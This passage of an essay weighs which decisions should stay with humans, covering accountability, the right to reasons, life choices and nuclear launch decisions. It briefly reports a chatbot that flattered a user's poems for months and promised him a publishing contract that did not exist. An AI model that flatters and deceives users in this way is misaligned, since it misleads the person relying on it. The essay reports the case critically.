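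Moor permanently reserved for people only decisions about basic goals and values, and which of these matter most. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that these decisions can't be separated from the rest, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. The bail score in Dane County, which was harsher than the judge, illustrates her point, because whoever chose its cut-off had already decided how much weight to give a defendant's liberty.

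Moor's rule can still hold despite this objection if legislators or the public set such weights openly. That is fairly easy with a score, whose cut-off anyone can read and change. It is much harder with a language model, which learns its weights from huge amounts of text and its trainers' ratings, without anyone writing them down.

### Accountability

A 1979 IBM training manual said that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Bonderud (2025) quoted the line in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, and answered "maybe" to the question of whether companies should now use AI for such decisions.

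IBM's conclusion follows only if nobody else can be held accountable for what the computer does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moor also observed that "one cannot sue a computer", but he concluded that people have a continuing duty to check how competent the computer is and whether using it is better than using a person.

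Blame is harder to assign when many people share it. Bonderud describes a Tesla that killed a motorcyclist in April 2024 while its "full self-driving" mode was on and the driver was looking at a phone. Police arrested the driver, but one could also blame the company, its programmers or the regulators. Weizenbaum foresaw in 1972 that "no human is any longer responsible" for a computer's output. But institutions full of people can also lose track of who is responsible, as happened with Robodebt.

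The law can make somebody pay for harm without requiring a person to decide each case. A revised European Union directive on product liability, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by a defect in it need not prove that anyone was careless. This would help a patient harmed by faulty software, but not someone wrongly refused benefits by an automated system. It also leaves victims without a guilty person to punish, which some want more than money.

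Optimists can fairly ask how many avoidable errors people should accept to keep a human making the decision. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8% of valid claims, a machine would wrongly refuse 5%, and each wrongful refusal costs the claimant $2,000. Insisting on an official then costs each valid claimant an average of $60 (0.03 × $2,000). Some might pay that to have a person answer for the decision. If the errors were deaths in surgery, the same gap would raise each patient's risk of dying by 3 percentage points, and hardly anyone would accept that.

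Keeping a decision human does the most harm when the stakes are high and the machine is much better, yet people usually most want humans to make high-stakes decisions. Accountability is a stronger reason to keep a person in charge when the machine is only slightly better, or when nobody has measured the difference.

Nearly everyone in the dispute could accept a weaker rule. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls that Weizenbaum's minimum demand of computer scientists was "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". Robodebt broke this rule, because a human clerk would have had no right to demand the money either.

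### The right to reasons

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. Danaher argues that because governments impose decisions on people who never agreed to them, legitimate decisions need both good results and a procedure that people can understand and take part in. If the most accurate algorithms are too complicated for people to follow, a government that adopts them may get better results but lose legitimacy. He doubts that people could successfully resist such systems, or that greater transparency would fully solve the problem.

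Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that a judge had considered his COMPAS risk score at sentencing. He could check the facts that went into the score but not how they were weighed, because the company that sold it kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the scores, with warnings about their limits, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence.

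But machine decisions need not be secret. Dressel and Farid matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a two-factor formula that would fit on one page, and any defendant could check the result. No judge can explain a prediction so completely. Judges can give reasons, but these may not be what led to their decisions, and the same is true of chatbots' fluent explanations.

In 1976, Buchanan similarly thought that a program would be less dangerous if it could explain its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, could do this. A doctor could ask which of its more than 200 rules had led to its advice. Moor reported that in an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommended treatments acceptable.

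Giving people reasons therefore often sacrifices less accuracy than it seems to. If judges make 100 errors, a published formula makes 80 and a secret model makes 75, a court that must give reasons can use the formula and make only 5 more errors than the secret model would. Keeping the judges would mean 25 more. Requiring reasons greatly reduces accuracy only where the best system that people can understand is far worse than the best system overall, as may already be the case in diagnosis. Many patients would accept an unexplained diagnosis that is more likely to be right, since they can refuse the treatment. Defendants have a better claim to an explanation because they can't refuse a sentence.

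People also want a chance to be heard. A claimant with unusual circumstances needs to reach someone who can change the decision, and a formula may have no place to enter those circumstances, even if its workings are fully explained. An agency could use the formula for ordinary cases and send appeals to people, but many claimants with good cases would never appeal.

Some defenders of human decisions would refuse to settle the matter by comparing how well people and machines decide. Most people would keep elections even if a machine reliably picked better governments, because choosing the government is part of what makes it theirs. This is a good argument for elections and perhaps for juries, but it is less convincing for benefit claims, where officials the claimant never chose already make the decisions.

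### Decisions that change the person who makes them

Weizenbaum's idea of choosing fits best when people decide what kind of life to lead. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used "opting" for big decisions that change the person who makes them, are hard to undo, and mean knowingly giving up another life. She distinguished this from drifting, in which people enter a new life through habit or circumstance. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. A student who accepts a career recommended by a system appears to have chosen it, but may never have questioned why it looked sensible.

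The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that better predictions can't fully settle some personal decisions. People can't know what some experiences will be like until they have them, and those experiences may change what they care about. Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone would have an 80% chance of being glad of their choice if they had children, and an 85% chance if they didn't. This doesn't show that remaining childless is better, because the parent and the childless person would judge their lives by different values, and somebody still has to decide which values to count.

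Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong, China, whose chatbot praised his poems for months, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract that did not exist, and gave him a place to meet an agent. A more reliable machine would have avoided this, so the case is poor evidence for the deeper problem, which would remain even if every prediction were accurate. Ji's paper is philosophical and does not measure how often people drift in this way.

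*Heads or Tails* (2021), by the economist Steven Levitt, gives optimists some support. Levitt invited people who were struggling with a decision to let a coin toss guide them. Among those facing important decisions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, people whose toss favoured a change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later than those whose toss favoured staying put. Weizenbaum had mocked computers for flipping coins "in much more sophisticated ways", but an ordinary coin helped some of these people, and a well-informed machine might help more.

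Levitt's volunteers had already failed to make up their minds, and they remained free to ignore the coin. His results therefore support taking advice about such decisions, but not handing them over. They also don't refute Paul's argument, because the people who reported being happier may have come to want different things.

It is hard to decide how many errors to accept here because people can't agree on what an error is. They can agree about parts of the decision. A machine may estimate an 18-year-old's chance of finishing a medical degree better than she can, and she would be foolish to ignore the estimate. Whether she wants a doctor's life is a separate question, and she gives something up if she leaves it to the machine, even if the machine predicts her answer well.

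### War and nuclear weapons

Some military decisions leave no time for a person to make them. A warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and navies have used automatic guns for this since the 1980s. People also make terrible mistakes under such pressure. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

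The decision to use nuclear weapons is different because there is almost no record to learn from. No government has ever decided whether to answer a nuclear attack, so nobody can compare people's error rate with a machine's. Exercises and simulations help, but their designers have to guess what a real attack would look like. Moor warned in 1979 that computers already made part of the decision to launch missiles, and that overconfidence in them was therefore especially dangerous.

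The best-known case for keeping people involved comes from 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The alarm was indeed false, set off by satellites detecting sunlight reflected from high clouds.

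Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He also had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody knows whether a different report would have started a war.

His case proves that a person can catch an error that a machine has missed, but it is weak evidence of how often people would do so. If officers recognise a false alarm with probability s, one success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of s below 5%. Three other well-known false alarms, in 1979, 1980 and 1995, also ended without a launch. The chance of four successes in four attempts is s⁴, which equals 0.05 when s ≈ 0.47, so even this record is compatible with officers failing about half the time. The record is also biased, because if one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count it.

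A better computer might also have reached Petrov's conclusion. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then be real only about 1% of the time, even before anyone considered how few missiles it showed. The Soviet system reported what its satellites detected without weighing how unlikely an attack was. Petrov's judgment is therefore a strong argument against linking alarms directly to a launch, but a weaker one against all use of machines to assess them.

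Some strategists want more automation. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster missiles could leave an American president too little time to respond, and that the United States should develop an automated system to guarantee retaliation. An enemy who knew that retaliation was certain might never attack. This is the most serious argument that human control could lead to deaths, since millions could die if deterrence failed.

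But a country whose nuclear submarines would survive an attack can retaliate later, so it gains little from deciding within minutes. A mistaken launch would be impossible to undo, so in the simple model of handing over too early or too late, only certainty would justify the handover. For such a country, keeping the decision human is worth the few errors a machine might avoid. A country with only a few vulnerable missiles has a stronger incentive to automate, which is a good reason for its rivals not to threaten those missiles.

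On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. An American defence law of December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. Russia took part in none of these statements. In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, over the objections of several nuclear-armed states. In 2026 human control still depended on national promises. No treaty required it, and countries had no agreed way to inspect one another's software.

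On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He said that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing.

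Neither the Pope's "oversight" nor the presidents' "human control" guarantees that a person will judge the evidence. A president with ten minutes to decide and an AI assessment that an attack is under way might simply approve the machine's recommendation. Petrov could doubt the satellites partly because he knew that ground radar should soon confirm any real launch. Leaders will need such independent evidence too, and they won't have it if the same AI system interprets both the satellite and the radar data.
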